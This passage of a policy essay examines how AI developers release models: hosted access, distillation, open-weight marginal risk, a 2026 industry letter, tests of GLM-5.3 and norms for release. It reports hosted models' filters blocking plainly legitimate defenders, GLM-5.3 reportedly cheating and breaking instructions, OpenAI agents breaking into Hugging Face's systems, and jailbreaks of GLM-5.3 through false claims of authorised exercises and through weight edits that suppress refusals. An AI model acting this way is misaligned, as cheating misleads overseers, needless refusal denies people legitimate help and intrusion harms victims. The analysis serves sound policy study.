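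Both companies can also revoke access later. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms, as of August 2026, let it suspend or end a customer's access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for the safety of its services or business.

Such terms are harder to defend here than they would be for ordinary software, because OpenAI itself argues that defenders have a narrowing window to prepare before attackers use AI at scale. If that is right, a mistaken refusal leaves somebody's systems exposed. Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer, and suggests that a trusted and neutral third party could decide which uses to permit. Toh and Jain go further and want public regulators or a standards body to run the tiers. They concede that thresholds set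 by law are slow and coarse, which is a drawback when both companies revise their programmes every few months. An outside body that heard only appeals would avoid most of that delay.

### Research from outside

How much a researcher can learn through an API depends on the study. Researchers can usually measure how truthful or biased a model's answers are by sending questions and reading the replies, and they measured both this way with GPT-3. To find out how easily a model takes on new behaviour, they need to fine-tune it. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its output, often requires the weights, as Solaiman and colleagues note. Finding out when an ability emerged requires checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves at intervals during training.

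Shevlane proposes giving researchers deeper access without handing over the model. Developers could give researchers special logins and let them query several checkpoints. They could also run a researcher's code on the weights and send back only the results, as some hospitals' data services do with patient records. It is an open question how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose this way before an attacker could reconstruct the model, and Shevlane names it as a priority for research.

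Even simple tests can go wrong, because a product often contains more than the model. Solaiman and colleagues warn that hidden filters can distort an outsider's impression of what a model can do. A researcher who tests Fable's knowledge of virology, for example, may be grading Opus for much of the test, because the product can switch models. Anthropic discloses the switch, so a careful researcher can account for it, but not every host does the same.

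Results from a hosted model are also hard to repeat because the provider can change the model without notice or retire it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of advanced cybersecurity requests, but customers will not be able to check that figure through the API after OpenAI removes the model on 1 February 2027. Someone who keeps a downloaded copy of a model can rerun the same version years later. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) treat replication as a more pressing concern than benchmark scores when choosing a model, and advise social scientists to start with small, open models.

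Another problem is that the developer chooses who examines the model. Most of the evidence for Fable's safeguards comes from Anthropic's own tests or from people it engaged, although it did publish the British institute's partial success against them. Solaiman and colleagues add that a developer who admits only the kinds of expert it prioritises may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. The two cybersecurity programmes do little to help, because they are for people who want to secure software, and neither has a tier for people who want to examine the model itself.

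### Depending on a supplier

Customers of a hosted model also face commercial risks. Stoltz and colleagues describe how users can become locked in to ChatGPT by building up prompts that work well with it but badly with other models. The supplier can then raise the price. It may also withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 three days after launch on US government orders.

Another drawback is confidentiality, because the logs that help Anthropic catch attackers contain its customers' work, sometimes including details of flaws they have not yet fixed. Anthropic says it does not train models on the stored data, and it records every time a person looks at it. It is also developing a system that would let companies keep the logs on infrastructure they control while automated monitoring continues. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the problem, but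 it has to pay for the machines and do its own monitoring.

### Copying a model through its answers

Others can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, even if its host keeps the weights secret. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the replies and trains another model to produce similar ones. This requires only the replies, which the host sells. Developers also legitimately distill their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, distilled its R1 reasoning model into much smaller versions, one of which can run on a personal computer.

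Distillation is therefore difficult to prevent with Shevlane's controls on reproduction. A host can forbid it, limit the volume of requests and look for suspicious patterns, but a rival can divide the work among many accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic publicly alleged this kind of activity in February 2026. At the launch of Fable 5, it again referred to large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train competing models "in authoritarian countries". It is concerned that someone could release nearly equivalent models without adequate safeguards. In July 2026, similar allegations against Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, drew a denial and doubts on technical grounds.

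Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute. A host's logs may show an unusual number of systematic questions sent from a group of accounts, but not what anyone did with the replies. A resemblance between two models is also weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and a developer that trains on web pages will train on some of it. Even if distillation occurred, it may explain only a small part of the new model's ability, and the rest could come from the developer's own data and engineering.

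Anthropic passes suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This should make the copied answers less useful without cutting off customers whom the classifier has flagged by mistake. Anthropic also tells users when it switches models, which is fair to honest customers but lets anyone copying the model discard the weaker answers and work out which questions to avoid. Vetted access is probably a better defence, since a few hundred identified organisations are easier to watch than the general public, but it works only as long as the developer is willing to forgo everyone else's business.

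### Reach and control

Solaiman and colleagues give reasons to doubt the common assumption that hosting a model is safer than publishing its weights. They note that a chat page lets people with no technical training use a model, including those who mean harm. They cite cases in which people consulted popular chat services in connection with terrorist attacks, and others in which early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard wrote malicious code. Running DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, on private hardware in early 2025 took some skill and about $256,000 worth of chips, so an unskilled attacker would have found a closed, hosted model far easier to use.

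Open weights compare less favourably once other hosts are considered. DeepSeek sold access to the same model for $0.27 per million input tokens, against $10 for GPT-4, so nobody had to buy chips to use it. Such hosts can also screen requests, but a person with bad intentions can look for one that doesn't.

A host also finds it harder to control use when it has very many users. Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a day and its classifiers flag 4% of them, which is within the range Anthropic reported for Fable. The host then has to find the few harmful sessions among 400,000 flagged each day, most of them presumably harmless. Solaiman and colleagues observe that monitoring at this scale is expensive and that competition pushes hosts towards wider access and less friction.

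Whether hosting a model is safer than releasing its weights depends on the kind of harm. Hosting is the more cautious choice for rare and very serious misuse by capable people, because the host has some chance of noticing and can stop serving them. For common misuse by people with little skill, the number of users and the quality of the screening probably matter more than who holds the weights. A host with a simple interface and almost no screening could well do more of this second kind of harm than the publisher of a model that costs a quarter of a million dollars to run, at least until someone compresses that model or rents it out cheaply.

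## Open-weight release and marginal risk

Anthropic could adjust Claude Fable's safeguards after launch because it hosts the model. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, could not do the same for GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights, because everyone who had downloaded the model kept their copy on machines that Z.ai could not monitor.

### Five properties

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences between models with public weights and all others, which it calls "closed" even when anyone can buy access. First, more people can get an open-weight model, because a developer that restricts downloads to certain users can rarely enforce the restriction. In March 2023, for example, the first LLaMA spread beyond the researchers Meta had approved. Second, users can customise the model much more deeply than a host would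 let them. Third, they can adapt and run it on their own hardware, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. Fourth, the developer can't take the model back. Fifth, the developer can't by default monitor or moderate what people do with it, although companies that rent out ready-to-use copies know which models they serve and could help.

Most of these differences are matters of degree. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some hosted models, and a popular API reaches more people than an open-weight model that needs sixteen expensive chips. But publishing weights is irreversible. A host that misjudges a model can withdraw it the same day, and a developer that wrongly withholds weights can publish them next month, but a developer cannot recall weights it has published. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, though waiting also keeps the model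 from everyone who would have used it well.

Users also benefit because nobody can recall the weights. AISI, the British institute that tested Fable's safeguards, says one advantage of open weights is a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. Some of its own safety research requires open weights.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Irreversibility matters much less if the model adds little danger. Kapoor and colleagues argue that earlier research had mostly failed to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, a language model may give accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but publishing the model changes little if a web search gives the same information. They cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve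 people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They also doubt that information is the main obstacle to such an attack.

Their method has six steps. The table shows it applied to one of their two examples, automated vulnerability detection, which is the use of software to find flaws in other software.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Automated vulnerability detection, early 2024 |
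|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack |
| Existing risk | How much of the harm occurs without open models | Attackers already have free search tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must cover them all |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' use of the same search tools |
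| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the web, older tools or a hosted model | No known case of successful malicious use; a host could monitor requests but would struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| Ease of new defences | Whether defenders can adapt | Defenders can use models too, and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What must hold for the conclusion to stand | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not sharply shift the balance |

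Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in their first example but high in their second, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images existed long before open image models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with cruder methods. But people can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and anyone can then use the fine-tuned model without special skill. The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop their spread. Kapoor and colleagues suggest acting against the fine-tuned models and the sites that distribute the images.

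Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Different researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why they kept failing to address each other's arguments. An incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it can't establish on its own whether open models have increased the risk. The low rating for vulnerability detection rests partly on the absence of known cases, at a time when the models were weak and nobody could see most of what people did with them.

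Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, companies with a stake in open models. They acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding the model, so developers cannot use it alone to decide whether to publish. It also omits dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

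### Moving baselines and rare disasters

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by 10% over the level before its release. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet together they have raised the expected harm by about 61%. An analyst could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, but the fifth developer would then be held responsible for the harm added by the other four.

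It is also unclear what should count as already available. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, by the nonprofit SaferAI. On cybersecurity and biology, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the potentially harmful tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. GLM-5.2 added nothing new compared with what hosted models can do, but it added a good deal compared with what they will do on request, which is what matters to an attacker. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos likewise distinguished the frontier of capability from the frontier of risk.

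Researchers can count recorded scams and fake images, but they have almost no evidence for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 100,000, and that such a pandemic would kill 50 million people. The release would add 500 expected deaths a year, but no experiment could distinguish that increase in risk from zero. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot demonstrate safety. Zhang also reports that Anthropic, even after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic hosts that model, it can still tighten the safeguards.

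Kapoor and colleagues in effect ask those who claim a risk to show evidence of it. If the risk is a pandemic, that evidence could come too late. But if developers had to prove safety, they could release almost no capable models, since nobody can prove that one is safe. It seems reasonable to demand less evidence of risk when the possible harm is larger and harder to undo, but how much less is a judgement that the six steps don't settle.

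Another difficulty is that developers test a model as it is at release, but people may later connect it to software that lets it work unattended for hours, train it on new data, merge it with other models or give it information that did not exist at the time. A host can retest the model after such changes and respond. The publisher of an open-weight model can also retest it, but can't do anything about the copies people already have. The image models, for example, became so good at depicting a particular victim because other people fine-tuned them. This objection is strongest when an open model has no successor. If newer open models keep appearing, an attacker with better tools will probably use those tools with a newer model, so the old release adds little risk.

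Zhang proposes to make such assessments more precise by specifying in advance the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would expand the first of the six steps, and might at least reveal when analysts who disagree about a model are imagining different attackers.

### What people gain from public weights

Releasing a model openly can be justified even if it carries some risk. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). The developer of a hosted model alone decides what it may do for all customers, whereas customers who have the weights can change the model's behaviour if they disagree with the developer's choices.

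In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face staff wanted an AI model to help analyse the attack. Their questions triggered the safety filters of hosted models, which did not distinguish them from attackers even though they were plainly defenders, so they used an open model instead. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in showing that open models are useful, because its business is hosting them, but vetted-access programmes exist to solve the problem it ran into.

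Safeguards on hosted models can also get in the way of research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated how people behave online, including abuse that most hosted models would have refused to write. Open weights save money too, because people who download them don't have to pay for training again. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU hours, or about $6 million at early-2024 rental prices. But this saving does little to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

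Public scrutiny is a weaker argument for open models than supporters' comparison with Linux suggests. A large community finds and repairs flaws in the Linux operating system by reading its source code, but nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its billions of weights. In Scientific American, a researcher named Landay advises organisations to be cautious about open-weight models whose training they cannot examine, because "We might not know what's in there". Repairs also spread less well, because anyone who prefers the faulty version, as an attacker might, can keep it after the publisher trains a better one.

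Stanford HAI, a research institute, says Chinese open-weight models are widely adopted around the world and attributes part of their success to government support, which may not last. It expects this adoption to change which countries' technology people rely on. A company that downloads a Chinese model to avoid depending on an American supplier may still depend on the Chinese developer for the next version. Precise adoption figures are hard to get because developers do not see who runs their models, which also makes misuse hard to detect. Download counts would not help much, since a single download may serve one hobbyist or a hosting company's million customers.

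### The letter Anthropic did not sign

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned the argument about open weights into a political dispute. The model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as being on the same side, opposite researchers and startups who wanted broad access. Critics, including the administration's adviser David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

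The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits the letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by 3 August Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 companies and organisations.

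The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. They argue mainly that defenders need comparable models if attackers use advanced AI, and that many teams working with open models can find and repair flaws that a few companies would miss. They add that "closed" models, their term for all models without public weights, can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

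On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies as founding members. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the alliance wants regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". In its announcement, Nvidia acknowledged a need for both open and closed models.

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply on the same day. Amodei denies that the company has ever advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. He argues that this risk does not depend on whether weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is misuse, where open models may carry more risk.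 He argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would need to be global, so China's government would have to agree to them.

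Amodei never states outright why Anthropic did not sign the letter. The reply accepts much of it, including its points about competition and customers' control, but rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. The main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from materials that are easy to buy, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The balance is less lopsided in cybersecurity, but Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Zhang adds that defenders hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into the systems that most need protection.

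Both sides favour testing, so they are closer than the summer's headlines suggested. But the signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm, whereas Amodei wants them to be based on tests done before release. The signatories' rule is defensible for software flaws, which people can often repair after the first attacks. It is a poor rule for a pandemic, and it is poorly suited to open-weight release because nobody can undo one.

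Each party also stood to gain from its own position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and would lose sales under the export controls that Amodei supports. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers that models run on. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, many of which want cheap models to build on. Moonshot gives away its weights but sells API access. OpenAI and Google seem unlikely signatories because both earn money from models whose weights they keep, but signing required little of them, since the letter contains requests to policymakers and doesn't commit signatories to publish anything.

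Anthropic earns its revenue from hosted models, and in July it was preparing to go public. The Next Web quotes one critic who thought the company had not signed because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model startup 01.AI, found Anthropic's absence from the list of signatories more interesting than the list itself. Amodei answers that protection from competition has never been the goal. The chip controls and the action against distillation would still hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But Amodei had made the same arguments about open weights for years, and signing would have been the easier choice for a company about to sell shares.

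### GLM-5.3

When the letter appeared, the evidence on cyberattacks was fairly reassuring. The American and British government institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never made the browser run code of the attacker's choosing, the most severe outcome. The most capable proprietary models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off. Yet CAISI, the American institute, rated Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model until then.

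Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, but that restriction seems hard to enforce on anyone who downloads the model.

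On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%. Mythos Preview did so in 6% and Kimi K3 in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. With so few successes the ranking is rough, but the results do separate GLM-5.3 from Kimi K3, which had been public for only a couple of months.

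Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for new flaws. In about a day, with less than an hour of human attention, it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. They reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another test, they gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, and it built a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

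The other half of the report concerns safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but it cooperated 64% of the time when the researchers falsely presented the request as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they used another simple manipulation. They then altered the weights to suppress refusals, and the new version cooperated in every case with broadly the same scientific ability. Several outside developers had published similar versions within days of the launch. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, but the comparison is partly unequal because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. Researchers are trying to build open models that withstand such tampering or never learn the dangerous material, but so far no method has stopped every attack.

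Tom's Hardware questioned how many attackers could afford any of this. It calculated that renting eight suitable chips costs about $30 an hour, so generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. It also noted that altering even the Flash version took about $4,400 of computing time. These sums would deter a teenager, but not a criminal gang or a government. The estimates are also too high, because an attacker can download a version that someone else has altered, and because the calculation assumes that the eight chips generate only one stream of text when they can generate many at once. Tom's Hardware also suggested that the report might reflect the fears of companies losing customers to cheaper open models, but called its own suggestion "mere speculation".

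Anthropic has an interest in the findings, which support its decision to withhold Mythos Preview and make a cheaper competitor look dangerous. But the main result does not depend on trusting Anthropic. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, about four months behind the American frontier. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also saw the model complete multi-stage attacks. Irregular found that the model broke instructions in other tests, so scores from automated benchmarks should be interpreted with some care.

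The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks therefore looks larger than the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave vulnerability detection in 2024. GLM-5.3 was a real addition to what attackers could already use, because earlier open models almost never completed such an attack and stronger hosted models refused or reported suspicious requests. How much harm follows depends on the assumption in the last row of their table, that defenders keep better access to the best tools. Some of the frontier models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users, so the assumption held for approved security teams, who had a lead of about four months. A volunteer who maintained open-source software without that approval had no such lead and could download GLM-5.3 on the same day as the attackers.

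## Proposals for a community norm on release

Z.ai alone decided when to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. The volunteers who maintain software the model could attack had no say, nor did Anthropic, which had kept a model of similar hacking ability from the public. A community norm would give outsiders some influence over such decisions even where no law applies. People have been trying to establish one since at least 2019, when OpenAI completed the staged release of GPT-2, partly to set an example for the field.

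### What makes a rule a norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and would prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. They must also believe that enough others expect them to follow it, which is a normative expectation. Some people must also believe that someone might punish a breach or reward compliance. Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it.

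Norms of this kind matter where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Suppose two developers have each finished a powerful model and can either test it for three months or rush it out now. Using the payoffs from Bicchieri's example, each gets 3 if both test and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A developer that cares only about these payoffs will rush whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A norm follower most prefers that both test, then that both rush, then that it rushes alone, and least prefers that it tests alone. It will test if it expects the other to test, and otherwise it will rush. Two norm followers could both test or both rush, depending on what they believe about each other.

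Other kinds of rule can produce the same behaviour for different reasons.

| Kind of rule | Why people follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | It suits each of them, whatever others do | Selling API access to recover the cost of training |
| Company policy | Management adopted it and can change it | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Technical standard | Products have to work together, or customers want certification | A shared file format for weights |
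| Law | The state can punish a breach | The EU's AI Act |
| Social norm | They expect others to follow it and to think that they should too | Testing before release because other developers test and would object to a rush |

An observer can't tell a norm from a common practice just by watching. Bicchieri's example of a practice is toothbrushing, which people would continue if everyone else stopped. A company that keeps its weights secret to protect its revenue would probably still do so if all its rivals published theirs. To identify a norm, one has to find out what people would do if their expectations of others changed.

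Norms are also hard to create on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares them to a grammar, which nobody designed, and cites the argument that norms, unlike laws, cannot easily be changed deliberately. One hypothesis is that norms of cooperation emerge in close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, but there is evidence that new norms can also form quickly among strangers.

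### Who the community is

Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so a rule could be a norm among American laboratories but not among Chinese laboratories or hobbyists. Even the well-known developers disagreed about release in 2022. Liang and colleagues noted that EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release, while OpenAI offered the public an API. Microsoft limited its API to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models.

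A norm about the first publication of a frontier model needs the support of the developers who can train one. They are few and watch each other closely, so such a norm looks promising. Many more people can alter a published model and upload the result, including students, companies and anyone with a rented chip and an account on a hosting site. A norm about altered versions needs their support too, and most of them have never met. The companies that host downloadable models also belong to the community, since they decide which files to carry.

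These groups also have different things to lose. An academic depends on the good opinion of reviewers and conference organisers, a company depends more on customers and investors, and a hobbyist may not depend on anyone in the field.

### The case against deciding alone

Besides the danger of a single careless release, Liang and colleagues point to a collective action problem in which companies underinvest in responsible development because they benefit from moving fast. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) illustrate a similar point with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting by BP. They also argue that people are more likely to accept a decision, even one they would not have made, if the process was fair.

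A group of developers can release too much even if none of them is greedy or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose ten developers have equivalent models, and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. All ten want only what is best for everyone. Each tests its model and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, in which case it releases the model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 65%.

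If N developers each independently err with probability p, the chance of a mistaken release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, that chance is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty. To keep the group's risk to 10%, ten developers would each need an error rate of about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, even when the group's average judgement is sound.

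The 65% figure is probably too high for language models because it assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers use many of the same benchmarks and read the same papers, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided perfectly, the risk would stay at 10% however many developers there were. The real figure is presumably between 10% and 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could share their evidence and deliberate, defer to others, or require a stronger case for release when more developers are able to release. In one worked example, both the true value of an action and the error in each estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one party can act, it should do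 so if its estimate is above zero. If two can act, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

GPT-2 shows both the appeal and the weakness of this argument. Two students were enough to defeat OpenAI's delay. But according to the online magazine The Gradient (2022), nobody used GPT-2 to cause harm. If so, OpenAI was too cautious, and the students corrected that. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the argument more generally and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity.

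The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues discuss cases in which any one party can block an action, such as by a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Suppose a release would be beneficial, but ten reviewers each hold a veto and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the model dangerous. At least one of them would block the release about 65% of the time. A norm that let every objector stop a release would therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias against it. It makes more sense to defer to the group's overall judgement, especially when a mistake would be permanent, as with published weights.

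### The Stanford review board

Liang and colleagues designed their review board to produce norms out of many small decisions. Each decision would concern a particular researcher, purpose, model and form of access, because they thought it easier to weigh benefits and risks in a concrete case. The procedure has five steps:

1. A developer announces which models it can offer and which research on them it considers most important.
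2. A researcher submits a short proposal, ideally two or three pages, that explains the aims, the access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal and may put questions to the researcher.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

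Board members would come from universities, companies and civil society, and would need to understand both the models and their social effects. Liang and colleagues wanted developers on the board, since it might achieve little without them, but not in control of it, since the public would not trust a board dominated by developers.

Everyone involved would need a reason to take part. Researchers would get access to models they couldn't otherwise study. Developers would get advice and outside help, and would no longer be solely responsible for setting standards. They would give up little in return, because they could overrule the board. But the community would be able to see when they did, and Liang and colleagues expected the discussion itself to change some developers' minds.

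A developer that misjudges a model can still release it, because it has the final say. This looks like a fatal weakness if the aim is to overcome the unilateralist's curse, but it is less of a weakness if the aim is to create a norm. A public record of recommendations and decisions would show developers how often others follow the board and what the board expects of them, which are the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition.

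The board's narrow scope is a bigger problem. It would handle only research access, so it would have had no role in decisions about GPT-2's public release or the price of an API. A developer that publishes its weights for everyone does not need a board to select researchers. The developers most likely to take part already restrict access, but the norm is needed mainly to influence those that do not.

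In 2023, Seger and colleagues still listed the board among "proposals" for review bodies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai each made its own main release decisions in 2026.

### Guidance and joint practices

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is a broader attempt by Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. In its 2021 recommendations for AI research papers, the partnership urged researchers, their employers and conferences to consider the harm that a publication might do. The later guidance covers the models themselves.

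A developer chooses one of three types of model, from narrow to frontier, and one of four types of release: open access, restricted access through an API or other hosted service, closed development, or a research release. It then gets a list of practices, divided into a suggested minimum and further recommendations. For a narrow model with open weights, the minimum includes testing for foreseeable misuse and publishing a "key ingredient list", which can cover the model's size, computing power and approach to training data. The developer should also, where possible, build in safety features that users can't easily remove. A licence that forbids harmful uses is a further recommendation.

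The guidance also asks developers to define when they would not release a model at all. But developers choose the type of release before they see the list, so most of the advice concerns how to carry out a release rather than which type to choose. Developers can therefore follow the guidance and still disagree about whether to publish weights.

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, jointly published what they called preliminary practices for any organisation that develops or deploys large language models. The companies advised developers to set and enforce rules for use, reduce harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses, work with outsiders and share what they learned. However, enforcing rules for use requires control over the model, so the publisher of a downloadable model could only partly follow this advice.

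Much of the advice has since become routine among hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor requests and suspend customers who break their rules. That doesn't establish that the joint practices became a norm, because a host would probably remove abusive customers even if its competitors did not, for reasons such as its reputation and the threat of lawsuits.

### GPT-4chan

In the same month, researchers tried to punish what they saw as a breach. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, had fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with public weights, on messages from /pol/, a section of the anonymous forum 4chan known for racist and misogynist posts. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the forum as if they were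 people, and they wrote more than 30,000 messages in a few days. On 3 June 2022 he released a video about the project, and he also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

Hugging Face first rushed out a feature to restrict access to the model, and soon disabled downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded it over 1,400 times, and several of them had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the feature was not ready then. A staff member later said the company should probably have asked him to wait.

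Kilcher defended the release on the grounds of marginal risk, saying that nobody had documented any harm and that people could do the same things with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Gradient replied that releasing a model already tuned to produce hate speech made it easier for others to build a similar bot. It accepted that the model could help hate speech researchers, but thought he could have sent it to those who asked, as he offered to do with the records of the bots' conversations. Kilcher also noted that the model scored slightly better than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. However, all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of that test.

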